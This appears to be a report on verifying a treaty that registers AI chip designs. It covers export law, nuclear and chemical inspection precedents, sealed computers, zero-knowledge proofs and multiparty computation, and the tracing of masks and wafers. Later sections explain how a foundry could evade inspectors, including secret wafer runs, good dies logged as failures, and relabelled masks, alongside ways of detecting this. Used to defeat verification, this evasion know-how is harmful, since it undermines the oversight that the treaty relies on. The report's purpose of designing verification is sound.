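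The chemical law also lets companies claim compensation from the US government if inspectors take or reveal their secrets, because the treaty's confidentiality rules exempt the inspecting organisation from liability for leaks by its staff. A company must give a year's notice, during which the government tries to obtain redress by diplomatic and other means. If the company then presents a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. The law also imposes sanctions of at least ten years on an inspector for whose actions the United States has been held liable, and on any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. The U.S. Code separately requires the government to report possible industrial espionage during inspections and to identify the companies that claim to have lost secrets.

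A chip designer would find such a claim hard to prove. The court must consider, among other factors, whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. A rival might need three years to bring out a chip based on a stolen architecture, and could say it had learned the same things by buying the original. The sums would also be large, because designing a leading-edge chip can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A government that accepted this liability would have a strong reason to keep readable layouts away from inspectors wherever it could.

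### Export controls on the inspection itself

US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. The layout of an advanced AI chip is very likely controlled technology, since a foundry uses it to produce the chip. Showing it to an international inspector may therefore require a licence, depending on the chip, the inspector's nationality and the place. Sending the layout file to a custodian abroad would be an ordinary export. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors may need to run many tests during a chip's development, so applying for a licence each time would be impractical.

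The United States solved a similar problem for chemical inspections with a standing exception in the federal regulations (eCFR, *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). It covers controlled technology that foreign inspectors see or hear about at an inspection site. It also lets them later use abroad the knowledge and experience they gained in the United States, provided that business information stays confidential. An exception for a chip register could use much the same wording, but it should say whether inspectors may take copies, because a copied layout is exact, unlike an inspector's rough memory of how a reactor works.

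The neighbouring exception for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would be a poor model because it covers equipment and software sent to the agency but doesn't mention technology.

Exporting physical samples is a further difficulty. The chemical exception excludes samples that inspectors collect in the United States, and Congress barred them from leaving the country for analysis. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Export of IAEA safeguards samples* lets people export nuclear material in such samples without a licence under certain conditions. A verifier that wanted to compare sample chips with the registered layout would need a similar exemption, or a trusted laboratory in each country where it collected them.

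One country can't resolve the conflict alone. Examining an Nvidia layout at TSMC might require exceptions in both US and Taiwanese law, and China has its own controls on technology exports. The treaty should therefore oblige every party to make the necessary exceptions in its own law before registration begins.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors accept

The IAEA's model agreement for inspections, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), lets states keep sensitive design information on their own premises, limits the agency to the minimum information it needs, and allows a state to object to individual inspectors. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the matter goes to the agency's board. A similar right to object would help with export controls, since the United States could decline a Chinese inspector for Nvidia's designs and China could decline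 an American for Huawei's. The verifier would then depend on experts from other countries, many of whom would have worked for a foundry or a rival designer.

A state can also ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step in a nuclear plant. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat call this a "black box". Inspectors normally don't enter it on routine visits, but they can still account for the material that goes in and comes out. A foundry might want a black box around its optical corrections, but inspectors would still have to compare the masks with the registered layout. Uranium that enters a black box has to leave or remain inside, so a shortfall shows up in the accounts, whereas a foundry could take in a registered layout and make masks from a different one without any material going missing.

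The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the chemical inspections, has more detailed rules on handling secrets. Under its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant may stay locked up there. Inspectors must not record unrelated information they come across, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The OPCW gives governments at least 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to see confidential information about their territory.

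The staff's duty of secrecy continues after they leave, but the individual agreements they sign cover only the first five years after departure. That might be long enough to protect an accelerator's architecture, but it would be too short for the foundry's process secrets, since chipmakers use some processes for well over a decade.

Managed access means that a plant can hide things from inspectors as long as it finds another way to answer their questions. During a challenge inspection, which one government can request if it suspects another of a violation, the host may cover equipment, log off computers and put away papers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all, and can restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. In a fab, the host could cover the machine settings but show the mask store. In place of the restricted chemical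 analysis, inspectors could use software that reports only the properties relevant to the treaty.

The IAEA generally may not pass information from its nuclear inspections to any state. The OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, routinely gives its members the declarations they need to be assured of one another's compliance, although states can classify what they submit (OPCW 2008). For chip designs, the IAEA's approach seems better. China doesn't need Nvidia's declaration if it trusts the verifier's finding, and Nvidia would be unlikely to file an honest one if it expected China to read it.

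Baker concludes that secrecy was a manageable problem in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But in 2001 the United States rejected a draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it thought inspections would put companies' confidential information at risk. Baker also finds that the strongest inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, which suggests starting a register with a few types of chip.

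### The espionage objection

A central store of chip designs would make espionage much more rewarding. A spy who wants the designs of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei now has to break into several companies or their foundries. If one store held them all, a single break-in might be enough, and the victims could not make their designs secret again. The parties to an AI treaty would include the governments with the strongest motives to steal the files, and some of their citizens might work for the verifier.

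Hackers have targeted organisations like the proposed verifier before. In 2006 hackers working through servers in China broke into BIS's computers, and the bureau had to replace hundreds of them. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in a car parked beside the OPCW's headquarters.

A register would add to the risk of design theft by creating a second copy of the designs. Its defenders can reply that foundries have already concentrated the designs, which are at risk there too. Bloom and colleagues write that a single rogue employee at a fab could copy or sell a customer's layout. Lapedus (2020), in *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards*, reported that chipmakers were developing security standards for fab equipment because old machines were vulnerable and the data was valuable. But TSMC doesn't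 have to share control of its computers with its customers' rivals.

The verifier doesn't need a large store of readable files. It could leave most layouts sealed at the foundry or keep them encrypted with a divided key. Suppose experts examine 200 of a year's 1,300 layouts and need each one in readable form for two weeks. At any moment, a thief would find about eight readable files on average, and fewer in any one place if the experts worked at several sites. An expert could still remember what was in a file, but a single theft would not expose the whole collection.

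The damage from a theft would also be limited because a layout is tied to one foundry's process. A Chinese foundry couldn't make copies of an Nvidia chip from the TSMC layout, although studying the architecture would save its engineers some research.

Military chips are a harder case, because an enemy could use a layout to look for weaknesses or to find room for a hidden circuit. Governments would probably insist on exempting them. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state can withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use if it keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition, but it doesn't have to reveal anything classified about the activity. A chip treaty could similarly require governments to report the number of military wafers but not their designs. The treaty would have to set a low limit on that number, because a hundred exempt wafers could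 hold about 6,000 dies the size of an H100's.

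## Checking a design without reading it

A verifier mostly needs short answers about a design, such as whether its TPP, a measure of computing speed, is above 4,800 or whether it has more arithmetic units than the designer declared. In principle, the verifier can get these answers without its staff seeing the layout. The foundry could load the file into a sealed computer that displays only the answer. The designer could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the answer is right. Or the two sides could compute the answer together on scrambled data, a method called multiparty computation. A sealed computer could handle a full-sized chip today, but both sides would have to trust the machine. The cryptographic methods require less trust, but researchers have tested them only on circuits far smaller than an AI accelerator.

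### A sealed computer at the foundry

The model comes from nuclear inspections. An inspector can confirm that a container holds weapons plutonium by measuring its gamma rays, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment with an information barrier. A detector sends its measurements to a computer in a shielded box. The computer checks agreed properties, such as whether the plutonium's mass exceeds a threshold, and turns on a green or red light, which is all the inspector sees. Britain and Norway later built an information barrier together.

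For chips, the computer would sit in a locked room at the foundry, which already has the complete layout. A check might go as follows:

1. The foundry loads the layout, the netlist and its process rules.
2. The computer checks the layout against the registered commitment.
3. Software that both sides have inspected compares the layout with the netlist, counts the transistors and searches for multipliers.
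4. The computer works out the highest TPP the chip could reach and displays "above", "below" or "unclear".
5. Technicians destroy the memory and drives while both sides watch.

Destroying the memory matters because encryption can't protect a file while software is working on it. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021), a paper on breaking the industry's encryption standard for IP blocks, explains that a design tool has to decrypt a block and keep the readable version in memory while working on it. The paper suggests doing this work on a trusted server so that the customer's computer never decrypts the block.

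Restricting the output is easier. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that lay out chips, describes a local program that runs commercial design tools and gives the AI model only selected results, such as the number of rule violations, without showing it the foundry's files or the tools' full output. A verifier would need a stricter filter, because even a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot about a design. If inspectors could choose a new threshold each time, 20 questions would narrow a design's TPP to about a millionth of the original range. The agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance.

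### Trusting the machine

The foundry has to worry that the machine will leak the layout, and the verifier has to worry that it will display "below" for an accelerator. Inspecting the software is not enough, because someone may have tampered with the hardware that runs it.

Some commercial processors have a secure enclave, a protected area meant to keep data safe from the computer's owner. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, lists six things that users of an enclave have to take on trust:

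- The design is secure.
- The manufacturer followed the design.
- The chip's secret key did not leak during manufacture.
- Nobody with access to the chip can cheaply extract the key.
- Computations do not leak data through signals such as power use.
- Nobody can forge the chip's certificates about the software it is running.

Bellemare writes that the enclaves now used for blockchain projects are not secure against physical attack and depend on an honest manufacturer. Both are serious problems at a foundry, because its staff could get at the machine and the foundry may have made the processor. For example, TSMC makes AMD's server processors, so a check on TSMC that ran on one would depend on TSMC being honest.

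One alternative, which Baker and colleagues list as a development task, is to use small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure. Random selection would also help. If the foundry supplies ten supposedly identical machines, inspectors could choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the foundry has rigged one machine, the inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of using it. If it has rigged two or more, they will certainly take a rigged one apart. But they still have to recognise the modification, which might be a few altered gates among billions.

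In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University described a way around this for warhead inspections. They built a radiation-measuring system around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II, because nobody making those chips could have foreseen this use and sabotaged them. But the 6502 can address only 64 kilobytes of memory, and an accelerator's compressed layout may take up 30 gigabytes.

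One advantage of chip files over warheads is that the verifier can easily run the same file through several machines. The United States and China could each supply one, and a design would pass only if both displayed "below". China would not need to trust an American machine's result for an Nvidia chip, because its own machine would have checked the same layout.

TSMC would still have to prevent either machine from leaking the layout. It could shield the room against radio signals and release the answers at a fixed time, so that a delay could not carry a hidden message. Inspectors could also test the machines by slipping in layouts of known accelerators. A rigged machine might pass those tests and still clear any layout that contained a secret pattern of polygons, so testing would not remove the need for two machines.

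### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement about a secret file is true without revealing anything else about the file. A designer could use one to prove that a circuit has fewer than 100 million gates.

1. The designer gives the verifier a commitment to the circuit.
2. The two sides agree on a public program that reads the circuit, counts its gates and recomputes the commitment.
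3. The designer runs the program privately and records its state after every step.
4. The designer encodes this record as polynomials, formulas like 3x² + 5x + 1 but with far more terms. The program's rules become equations that the polynomials must satisfy.
5. The verifier picks random points, and the designer shows that the equations hold there.

The random check works because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is one million and the verifier picks at random from 2¹²⁸ points, a false equation passes with probability at most 1,000,000 / 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³³. The designer also mixes random numbers into the record, so the verifier learns nothing about the circuit from the values at those points. Real systems need further steps, including a check that the designer used polynomials of low degree.

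### Proofs about chip designs

Mouris and Tsoutsos's *Pythia* applied this method to IP blocks in 2020. A customer wants to test a block before paying for it, but the vendor doesn't want to reveal the design before being paid. With Pythia, the customer supplies test inputs, and the vendor simulates the secret netlist and proves that the outputs are correct. Each run also produces a keyed hash of the netlist, so the customer can check that the vendor hasn't switched circuits between tests.

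*Privacy-Preserving IP Verification*, by Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos, describes a later version that can also count gates by type and estimate power use and the longest delay through the circuit. The gate counter is the most useful part for a register. It outputs the totals, but a small change would make it output "above" or "below" instead. The delay estimate could help expose a designer who understated the clock speed. On standard test circuits, a quick version of it came within 5 per cent of the exact calculation. However, even the exact calculation ignores wire delays, which are a large part of the total on advanced chips. The two sides can agree on typical wire delays to add.

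These proofs take a lot of computing power. The researchers used a server with 96 virtual processor cores and 748 gigabytes of memory. Mouris and Tsoutsos found it impractical to prove more than 650 gates in one piece. The fastest arrangement was to split each circuit into pieces of nine gates and prove 12 pieces at a time. The largest circuit in the later paper has 25,697 gates, so it splits into 2,856 pieces.

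A disguised accelerator might contain multipliers that stay idle until someone sends a secret code. *zk-Sherlock*, by Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos, addresses a smaller version of this problem by looking for malicious circuits that activate only on a rare input. The designer proves whether every gate changed its value at least once during the tests. In eight clean circuits, 32 random sets of inputs were enough to switch every gate. The system caught the malicious circuits that the researchers planted in five test designs, although they estimated about a 6 per cent chance of missing one in the smallest design. Many of an accelerator's gates, such as those in its test circuitry, are idle for good reasons, so this method would probably raise many false alarms.

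### Proving what a circuit does

Simulation covers only the inputs that somebody tries. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) shows how to prove that a secret circuit matches a public specification for every possible input. The designer connects both to the same inputs and adds gates whose single output is 1 whenever the results differ. Software then finds a chain of logical deductions showing that the output can never be 1. The designer proves, without revealing the circuit, that each deduction is valid, though the verifier learns the length of the chain and roughly how many gates there are.

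| Secret circuit | Standard version | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating-point multiplier | 27 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 4-bit multiplier | 53 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5-bit multiplier | 424 seconds | 160 seconds |
| 6-bit multiplier | 4,125 seconds | 1,455 seconds |
| AES S-box, a small part of an encryption circuit | 4,951 seconds | 1,763 seconds |

The faster version reveals slightly more about the structure of the proof. For 4- and 5-bit multipliers, it still took about 2,500 times as long as checking the circuits openly. Each side had 80 gigabytes of memory, and checks of larger circuits ran out of memory or time.

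AI accelerators use 8-bit floating-point multipliers, so the 11-second result is encouraging. But each extra bit made the ordinary multipliers take eight or nine times as long to check. If the time kept growing ninefold with each bit, a 16-bit multiplier would take about 160,000 years. Chip engineers check wide multipliers with algebraic methods, and a zero-knowledge version of those might need much less computation. Shen and colleagues suggest splitting large designs into modules and proving each one separately.

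A designer could use such proofs to show that a block does what a public video standard requires. For a new processor, though, much of the specification is secret. Proving that a chip has no undeclared multipliers is also harder than proving that one block is a multiplier, because the proof has to rule out every other group of gates.

A chip's gate count puts a rough limit on its TPP. At 1.5 gigahertz, a chip needs about 33,000 multiply-accumulate units for 16-bit numbers to reach a TPP of 1,600. If each unit takes at least 1,000 gates, a chip with fewer than 33 million gates can't reach 1,600. This test would clear many small chips but not a phone processor, which has far more gates.

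### Computing the answer together

The checking program in a zero-knowledge proof is public, so a designer trying to hide an accelerator could study it and adapt the circuit to pass. Multiparty computation lets the verifier keep secrets too, such as patterns for recognising disguised multipliers.

*Garbled circuits for enabling privacy preserving safeguards* (Negus, Slaybaugh and Farley, 2020) explains one method and tests it for possible use in nuclear inspections. The two sides first write the check as a network of logic gates joined by wires. The verifier then picks two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each of the four possible input combinations of an AND gate, the verifier encrypts the correct output label with the two input labels, and then shuffles the four results.

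The designer receives one label for each input wire. With the two input labels for a gate, the designer can decrypt exactly one of the gate's four entries, which gives the label for the next gate. The designer can't tell whether a label means 0 or 1. The designer gets the labels for its own data through oblivious transfer, a procedure that keeps the verifier from seeing which labels the designer took. At the end, the verifier translates the last label into the answer.

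Negus and colleagues used this method to find an abnormal heartbeat in a 60-second heart recording, which stood in for data from a nuclear plant. Each comparison between two stretches of the recording used a circuit of 30,953 gates. Nearly 100,000 comparisons took about two days on a laptop, or just under two seconds each. The researchers conclude that the method has to become much more efficient to be practical.

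*Garbled EDA* (Hashemi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to chip-design software, to let an IP vendor, a chip designer and a software company work together without revealing the block, the process design kit or the software to one another. A register needs something similar, because a timing check depends on the foundry's confidential models as well as the designer's circuit. The team built a prototype for simulating circuits and cut the hardware it needed by up to a factor of five. But the prototype requires the IP vendor to trust the software company with the unprotected block, and a register could not rely on that much trust between rival countries.

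*MPℓ◦C*, by Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos, handles a larger circuit by giving up some secrecy. The vendor adds gates that make the circuit work properly only with a secret 128-bit key, and shares the locked netlist with the customer. The two sides run it together while the vendor hides the key and the customer hides the test inputs. On two servers, an encryption circuit of about 250,000 gates took 0.67 seconds when both sides were trusted to follow the rules, and 53.8 seconds with protection against cheating.

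This speed wouldn't help a register much. The method tests how a circuit behaves but doesn't count its multipliers. The verifier would also hold the locked netlist, which still shows much of the circuit's structure, and researchers have broken many locking schemes. Nvidia probably wouldn't give such a file to a body with Chinese members, who could keep a copy and wait for a better attack.

### The size of a real accelerator

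Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two dies. A simple logic gate takes four transistors, so the B200 is equivalent to about 52 billion gates, although much of it is memory. That is about 2 million times the size of the largest circuit in the Pythia tests and 200,000 times the size of the encryption circuit in the MPℓ◦C test. If MPℓ◦C's running time rose in proportion to the number of gates, running one set of test inputs with protection against cheating would take about 130 days.

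Mouris and colleagues call zero-knowledge methods impractical for realistic IP blocks, but general-purpose proof software has since become much faster. In May 2025 Succinct, which makes such software, announced that it could prove most blocks of Ethereum transactions in under 12 seconds each on a cluster of more than 100 graphics cards. Checking one of these blocks takes hundreds of millions of processor instructions.

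If the cluster can prove 300 million instructions in 12 seconds, and a program needs 100 instructions to read, hash and count each gate, proving the gate count of a B200 would take about 58 hours. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Still, even a proof that took a few weeks would be practical for a chip that takes years to design. Faster software would help less with the proofs of Shen and colleagues, because the chain of deductions can grow exponentially with the size of the circuit.

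### From the circuit to the layout

The chip experiments prove properties of a logical circuit, but the foundry manufactures a layout. A designer could commit to the netlist of a video processor, prove that it is harmless, and send the foundry the layout of an accelerator.

Pythia simplifies the circuit before proving anything about it, which puts its proofs a further step away from the silicon. It converts large gates into two-input ones and removes redundant blocks and unused wires. It might therefore remove a bank of multipliers that the designer left unconnected but intended to connect later by changing a few wiring layers.

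To close this gap, the proof has to start from the registered layout. The program would find every transistor, trace the wires through all the layers and compare the result with the netlist. Chip companies routinely run this check, but for a large chip it can take hours on many processors. If proving the check took 2,500 times longer than running it, as in the multiplier tests, a ten-hour check would take almost three years to prove on the same computers.

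Even proving that the layout matches its fingerprint takes a lot of computation. SHA-256 processes a file 64 bytes at a time, and each step is equivalent to about 22,500 AND gates. A 30-gigabyte layout needs about 470 million steps, or roughly 10 trillion AND gates. The register could reduce this computation by recording a second fingerprint, made with a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs, such as Poseidon.

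Proving a transistor count should be easier than proving a chip's function. Designers build most logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made layouts for individual gates. The layout file lists the type and position of each cell. The foundry could certify how many transistors each type contains, and the proof would total these counts over every cell in the file. It would also have to include any transistors that the designer drew outside the standard cells. For chips with licensed blocks, the foundry would have to produce the proof.

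A sealed computer avoids this gap because it reads the layout directly, so it is probably the only one of these methods that could classify a full accelerator soon. Zero-knowledge transistor counts might be more useful for military chips, because a government would not load their layouts into a machine supplied by a rival. The government could prove that such a chip was too small to be a powerful accelerator without revealing its design.

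## Linking the registered file to masks and wafers

After examining a registered layout, the verifier still has to trace that file into the mask data, check the finished masks against the data, confirm that the fab used only those masks, and count the wafers.

### Why the mask data differ from the layout

The foundry starts by adding shapes that the designer may not have drawn, including a protective ring around the die, dummy shapes that fill empty areas so that polishing leaves the wafer flat, and test patterns and alignment marks between the dies. Software may also combine several layers of the layout into one mask, or divide a crowded layer among two or more masks because the lithography machine can't print all the lines at once. In some processes the fab forms wires along both sides of temporary lines, so the mask shows lines that never become wires. The pattern on the mask is usually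 four times as large as the printed one, and some processes also shrink the whole design slightly.

Optical correction changes the shapes most. *A Morphological Approach to Inverse Lithography* (2026) notes that a mask and the pattern it prints can look quite different when the features are close to the smallest the machine can resolve. Correction software compensates by moving the edges of shapes and adding thin bars that affect the light but don't print. A newer technique, inverse lithography, starts from the desired pattern and works out a mask that should print it. The software has to avoid features narrower than the mask writer's beam, because the writer can't draw them. The resulting masks can be full of curves and blobs that look little like a circuit.

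### Matching the mask data to the registered layout

Designers already have a reason to check mask data, because a single faulty mask can ruin a chip project. Garg, Saxena and Kumar (2012), in *Mebes Data Verification*, describe the routine at the chipmaker Freescale. The team preparing the masks has the designers repeat its operations on their own copy of the layout, and waits for their approval before making the masks. One risk is that the mask team uses the wrong version of a layout when the designers have released several. A verifier would worry that somebody might substitute the wrong version on purpose.

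Engineers had been comparing the two files by eye, and Garg and colleagues propose automating the work:

1. Apply the foundry's layer operations to the original layout.
2. Convert the mask data to the same format, scale, precision and starting point.
3. Mark every area that is filled in one file but not the other.
4. Shrink each marked area by a fixed distance on every side, then expand whatever is left by the same distance.

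The last step removes the optical correction by shrinking each difference between the files by a set distance on every side, then expanding it by the same distance. If that distance is 4 nanometres, any difference narrower than 8 nanometres disappears. A 3-nanometre adjustment along the edge of a wire would vanish, but an extra wire 20 nanometres wide would shrink to 12 and then return to its full width. If nothing is left, the files differ only by small corrections.

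This works as long as the corrections are much smaller than the circuit's own features. On an advanced mask, the added bars and curves may be as wide as the wires, so the software would either flag thousands of harmless shapes or erase parts of the real circuit. The verifier could instead simulate what the mask will print and compare the result with the registered layout. Predicting what a given mask will print is easier than designing a mask to print a given pattern. An exact prediction requires the foundry's confidential model of its process, but a generic model of the light and the lens would probably be enough to tell a bank of multipliers from a video decoder.

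If the foundry will load its correction recipe into a sealed computer, the verifier can rerun the whole preparation without learning the recipe. For a large chip this could occupy thousands of processors for days, so it is more practical to rerun only parts of it. The correction at any point depends mostly on shapes within a micrometre or two, so the computer can process small windows separately. If a hidden bank of multipliers takes up 5 per cent of the die and the verifier picks 100 windows at random, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Random windows would probably miss a few altered wires that reconnect an idle block, so a design with many idle multipliers needs a full rerun of its wiring layers.

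Inspectors could also be present while the foundry ran its own software. They would check the hash of the input file, wait while the software ran out of their sight, and seal the drive holding the output until it reached the mask writer. Foundries would probably like this option best, since their recipe would stay on their own computers. But the software could replace one block with another during the run, so the inspectors should still rerun some random windows and compare them with the sealed output.

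### Inspecting the finished masks

Mask makers scan their finished plates for defects. *MATRICS X712 Series*, a product page from the Japanese company Lasertec for machines that scan masks used in older processes, lists two common methods. Die-to-die inspection compares neighbouring copies of a die on the same mask. Die-to-database inspection compares the mask with its data file and treats every difference as a defect. A verifier would need die-to-database inspection, because two copies of the wrong die would match each other.

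Mask makers also need die-to-database inspection for the largest accelerators. A standard lithography machine prints an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) at a time, so a mask for the H100's 814-square-millimetre die has room for only one copy. *Die-to-database inspections of optical patterned masks* (Wieland, Kormondy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method works for masks with one die or several, and gives examples from an Intel mask shop. The method requires a scanner with fine enough resolution, computers to prepare the data and separate real defects from noise, and enough storage and network capacity to connect them. The American toolmaker KLA sells a machine for more advanced masks. Its product page, *Teron™ 647eS2*, lists support for curved shapes and for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) masks, which are used for the finest layers.

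The verifier could therefore use equipment that mask shops already own. An inspector would watch the scan, record the mask's serial number, and confirm that the reference file had the same hash as the mask data already traced to the registered layout. Without the hash check, a perfect scan would show only that the mask matched whatever file somebody had loaded. Inspectors could test the scanner with a mask containing deliberate errors, as mask makers do when they evaluate a new machine.

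If the verifier receives 1,300 declarations a year and each design needs 60 masks, it would have 78,000 masks to track, or about 214 a day. For comparison, 11 companies reported making 599,536 masks in Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results*, of which 2,789 were for EUV machines. Inspectors might attend the scans of five masks in each set, chosen from the transistor layers and the lowest wiring layers, or about 18 scans a day. The average turnaround in the survey was 11 days for masks from 7 nanometres up to 11, so waiting a week for an inspector would be a serious delay.

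Fabs inspect masks again when they arrive and periodically afterwards, according to Lasertec. An inspector could compare one of these later scans with the original scan to see whether somebody had swapped the mask.

An IBM patent, *Secure fingerprinting of a trusted photomask* (2024), describes a way to tell from a wafer which mask the fab used. The mask maker adds tiny bumps to the edges of some lines, typically 1 to 50 nanometres high, and varies their height and spacing from place to place. Under a microscope, the bumps look like ordinary roughness. The customer, who knows where they are, shines a signal on the matching parts of a finished wafer and converts the reflection into a signature. A representative at the fab can check the first wafer before approving the rest of the order.

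A verifier could ask mask shops to add such bumps at secret locations. A fab that drew its own mask for a different chip would not know where to put them. But a foundry that makes its own masks has the file containing the bumps, so any mask it writes from that file will include them. The method is therefore better at detecting a substituted design than at detecting a duplicate mask made for extra production. It also cannot help the inspector find wafers that the fab hides.

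### Following the masks and counting the wafers

Masks carry barcodes and identification numbers, according to *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022), a survey of the data that chip production generates. The fab keeps its masks in protective pods, often in an automated store. When a lithography machine loads a mask, it can read the barcode and log which wafer lot it exposes with that mask and when. At wafer test, the fab records the lot and wafer numbers, which dies failed, and how many wafers it discarded.

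Designers already worry about overbuilding, because a dishonest foundry could sell the surplus chips on the grey market (*A Survey on Split Manufacturing*, 2020). Researchers have proposed locking each chip until the designer releases it after testing, but *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* notes that this requires new industrial practices and that many design companies still have to trust the foundry almost blindly. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to help a verifier count its chips, since it would lose money if a foundry sold them secretly, but a designer working for the same government as the fab would not have that reason.

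Nuclear inspectors regularly check a plant's declared accounts of its material, as Baker describes. For a fab, the basic account over any period is

missing wafers = wafers in process at the start + wafers started − wafers finished − wafers scrapped − wafers in process at the end

The answer should be zero. But a fab that keeps a secret run out of its books entirely will also get zero, so the verifier has to compare the books with other evidence.

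Suppose a fab declares an order for 10,000 wafers of a registered accelerator, with 60 dies on each. It scraps 100 wafers before they reach the gate layer and another 100 later. It also strips and re-exposes 200 wafers at the gate layer because of printing errors, which is routine. Of the dies on the 9,800 finished wafers, 70 per cent work, and each working die goes into a package with six stacks of HBM. The fab also secretly runs 250 more wafers with the same masks and yield. For simplicity, assume that it loses none of the secret wafers and that packaging causes no losses.

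| Record | Expected from the declaration | Actual figure | Who else could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers used | 10,000 | 10,250 | Wafer supplier |
| Exposures with the gate mask | 10,100 | 10,350 | Nobody, unless the machine keeps a sealed log |
| Wafers tested | 9,800 | 10,050 | Testing company, if the fab uses one |
| Good dies packaged | 411,600 | 422,100 | Packaging house |
| HBM stacks used | 2,469,600 | 2,532,600 | Memory makers |

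The secret run produces 10,500 good dies. To hide it, the fab has to explain 250 missing blank wafers, falsify the exposure log, and get 63,000 HBM stacks that nobody will report. The wafers are the easiest to explain, because fabs use many test wafers and could claim these were among them. Getting the HBM is probably the hardest part.

### Hiding good dies as failures

The fab could get the same number of dies without starting any extra wafers, so every wafer count would still match. If it takes 10,500 good dies and records them as failures, it reports 401,100 good dies out of 588,000, a yield of 68.2 per cent instead of 70.

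Random variation would not hide this. Suppose the yield of an ordinary 25-wafer lot varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The order contains 392 lots, so their average should vary by only about 5 / √392, or 0.25 points. The missing 1.8 points are about seven times that. But the verifier doesn't know that the true average was 70 per cent.

It could estimate the average from other chips made on the same production line. A simple model gives

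yield = e^(−area × defect density)

For a die of 8.14 square centimetres, a density of 0.04 fatal defects per square centimetre gives a yield of 72.2 per cent, and 0.05 gives 66.6 per cent. If the verifier can't narrow the density further, it has to accept any reported yield between the two. The fab could then report 66.6 per cent and take about 20,000 good dies, almost twice as many as the secret run produced. The real uncertainty may be larger, because a "failed" die may only have missed a particular grade.

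This would be a bigger problem at Chinese fabs. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that the Chinese foundry SMIC made and sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machines. It used older machines, which have to print a dense layer in several passes. The extra passes make defects more likely and drastically lower the yield. If a verifier knew only that the yield on the same 9,800 wafers was between 30 and 50 per cent, the number of working dies could vary by 117,600. Relying on yield figures would therefore give the US government much less assurance about SMIC than it would give China about TSMC.

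Keeping the rejects would help more than improving the model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, although its proposal is for specially equipped AI chips. Counting rejected ordinary dies could be fairly simple. A sawn wafer sits on a sheet of sticky tape, and a machine picks off the good dies and leaves the bad ones behind. An inspector could count the gaps on the tape and compare the total with the number of good dies declared. To fill 10,500 gaps, the fab would need 10,500 similar dies that were not already in the accounts.

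### Locking equipment to an approved design

Onni Aarne and James Petrie propose a stricter control in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They suggest that manufacturing equipment could be locked to one approved design, and a representative of an international body would have to authorise each machine before it could produce a different design. Staff from each major bloc would be on site at all times, and the fab would strictly limit who could enter.

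They propose this for a fab that makes guarantee processors, security chips that would monitor AI chips from inside the same device. Such a fab could make one standard design for years, so the representative would rarely have to open the lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lighter approach for chip factories in general, in which inspectors would make random visits to check that production lines were not making unregistered AI-relevant chips and that registered machines were still on their registered lines.

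A commercial fab may switch among many designs in a day, so nobody could approve every change in person. A more practical lock might make the lithography machine accept only masks whose barcodes are on a list signed by the verifier. But someone could copy an approved barcode onto another mask. To prevent this, the machine would also have to recognise the mask's pattern, or inspectors would have to control the mask store. Foundries would also object that a fault in the lock could stop production for all their customers.

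### Undeclared masks

*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a rogue employee at a foundry who uses a separate mask to put a malicious circuit into a few bank cards from a batch of at least 100. Standard tests would probably miss the altered cards. A fab could do the same on a larger scale by making a secret set of masks for an accelerator and labeling them with the barcodes of a registered phone processor.

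The exposure log would then look normal. The 250 accelerator wafers would appear as phone wafers, and the totals for blank wafers and machine use would be correct. But at roughly 600 dies per wafer, the packaging house would receive up to 150,000 fewer phone processors than it should. The fab would need the phone company's help to cover this up, or would have to blame unusually low yield that month.

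A cheat would also have to get the secret masks made. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists EUV masks and the blank plates they are made from among the items inspectors should track with barcodes or radio tags. If each plate takes 12 hours to write, a full set of 60 occupies a mask writer for a month. That month should appear as a gap in the machine's log, and the machine often belongs to a separate company. A cheat who only had to change a few wiring layers would need far fewer plates.

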